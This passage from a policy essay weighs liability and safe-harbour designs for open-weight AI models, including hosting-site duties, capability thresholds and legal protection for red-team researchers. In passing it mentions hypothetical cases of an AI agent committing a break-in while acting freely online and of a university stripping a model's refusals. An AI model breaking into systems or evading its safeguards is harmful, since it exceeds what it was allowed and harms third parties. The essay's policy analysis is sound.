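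Lawmakers could adopt the other half of the CRA's compromise by creating a steward role for hosting sites. A site might have to record who uploaded a model, check files for malicious code, publish a policy on removals and cooperate with authorities. In return, it would face no fines for other people's models. The CRA's definition of a steward doesn't fit a site that accepts almost anything, so lawmakers would have to write a new one. To protect sites from lawsuits as well, they would have to say so explicitly, since the CRA protects stewards only from fines.

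Full immunity would go too far because it would protect a site that kept a model online after receiving credible evidence that it was illegal. A site should lose its protection if it ignores a specific and well-supported complaint. Companies could abuse this rule by complaining about research that embarrasses them, so the uploader would need a chance to reply. Some sites already let uploaders approve each download request. This is often better than deleting a model that is useful to researchers but dangerous if anyone can download it, although someone has to decide who is a real researcher.

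### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert proposes that each party should answer for the choices it controls. He compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences, and a bar may be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then causes harm. In AI, the developer would answer for testing and the decision to release, the host for the provenance and integrity of the files, the product builder for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

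This gives sensible results in most of the cases so far. The business that let its agent act freely on the internet would pay for the break-in, unless the developer had hidden or carelessly missed a serious fault. The university would be liable for removing the refusals, but not for everything else the model can do. The non-profit would be liable for a sparse autoencoder that contained malicious code, but not for what the model wrote.

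But a developer could use the principle to escape responsibility by giving up control. A developer that sells access to its model can watch for misuse and may be liable for failing to stop it. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer detect or stop misuse, and the only person left to sue may be an anonymous criminal. Buytaert partly answers this objection by treating the release as a choice in its own right. A court would then have to decide whether the release was reasonable, and it would need more than the principle to do so.

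His test for blocking a release, a much more drastic step, is a useful starting point. A government would need clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or comparable harm, which excludes ordinary fraud. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this test, though he expected one eventually would.

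The first question would also help a court assess the university. Thousands of models without safeguards are already available, so publishing another one of ordinary ability adds little risk. If the university published a version of the most capable open model without safeguards a day after that model's release, it would add much more risk, and a careful researcher might share that version only with other laboratories.

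A capability threshold would turn this kind of judgement into a fixed rule. Developers could freely publish models below the threshold, but would need tests, stronger safeguards or permission for models above it. Because so much research uses small models, even a cautious threshold would not affect most of it. Small developers, including those that publish their training data, would also be spared.

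Lawmakers usually base thresholds on the number of calculations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably measure every dangerous ability in advance. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Such a threshold may also cover a large model that is harmless, which hurts research. Regulators could use the number of calculations to decide which models to test, and base any restriction on the results.

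Blocking a dangerous model would also keep its weights from researchers who study such dangers. MacCarthy expects a US ban to work partly because hosting sites and cloud companies would have to obey it. American universities depend on the same services, so the ban might affect them before it affected a criminal abroad. Any power to block releases, including the one in the SAFE AI Act, would do less damage to research if it let vetted outside researchers examine the withheld weights on secure computers. The Act's government evaluators would see inside the models, but they could not replace researchers who choose their own questions and publish the answers.

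### What would the two safe harbours protect?

The Manhattan Institute's proposed "safe harbor for open weights" would protect companies from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and not from lawsuits over harm. AI companies have asked Congress for permission to work together on security threats, including the theft and imitation of their models. The institute would grant it only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

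This is the only one of the six designs that would actively increase the supply of American weights for researchers. A schedule would also let them plan projects and build tools that last. The proposal tries to prevent dangerous releases by requiring the evaluation first.

The scheme's weakness is that it does not change liability rules. If Congress also passed a strict liability law, a company in the scheme would have promised to keep publishing models while facing claims of unknown size over each one. It could reasonably decide that permission to cooperate was not worth the risk. The scheme also has a drawback for the public, because companies allowed to discuss security together can find it easier to coordinate on other things, such as prices or the pace of releases. The scheme would need close supervision and some limit on damages for developers that had passed the evaluation.

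Such a limit could work like the safe harbour that the Biden administration proposed for secure software. A developer that had completed specified tests and published the results would not owe damages for deliberate misuse by strangers, unless it had concealed a known danger. This would reward testing and reduce the fear that an honest test report will be used as evidence against the developer. But victims would lose claims that might have succeeded, and developers would have little reason to look for dangers that the specified tests don't cover. The tests would therefore need frequent revision. For a very large accident, a public compensation fund may be fairer than leaving victims with nothing.

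A different problem is that companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that red-teamers do, and a company can suspend the account of someone who tries it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close their accounts. They suggest that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that companies do not just choose researchers who are friendly to them.

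The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already commits companies that sign its safety chapter to give some independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk. The companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing confidential data and following the company's procedure for reporting flaws.

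The obvious danger is that people with bad intentions will call themselves researchers. Conditions on disclosure help, as does limiting the promise to testing, so that it does not cover the use of what a tester finds. The more serious limitation for open models is that the university and the non-profit do not need an account to test weights on their own machines. The promise would help them compare the downloaded model with the company's hosted version, which may have extra safeguards. They would still face legal risk if they published an altered model, because the company can waive only its own claims against a researcher, not those of a stranger whom somebody harms with the researcher's work.

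Only legislation or the courts could deal with those claims. A legislature might, for example, presume that a researcher took reasonable care if she followed published guidance on sharing altered models and attack tools. The guidance could allow open publication for models of ordinary ability and require restricted sharing for the most capable ones. A victim could still rebut the presumption by proving recklessness. Researchers would have to help write the guidance, because rules that were too strict would stop outsiders from checking whether a developer's safeguards work.
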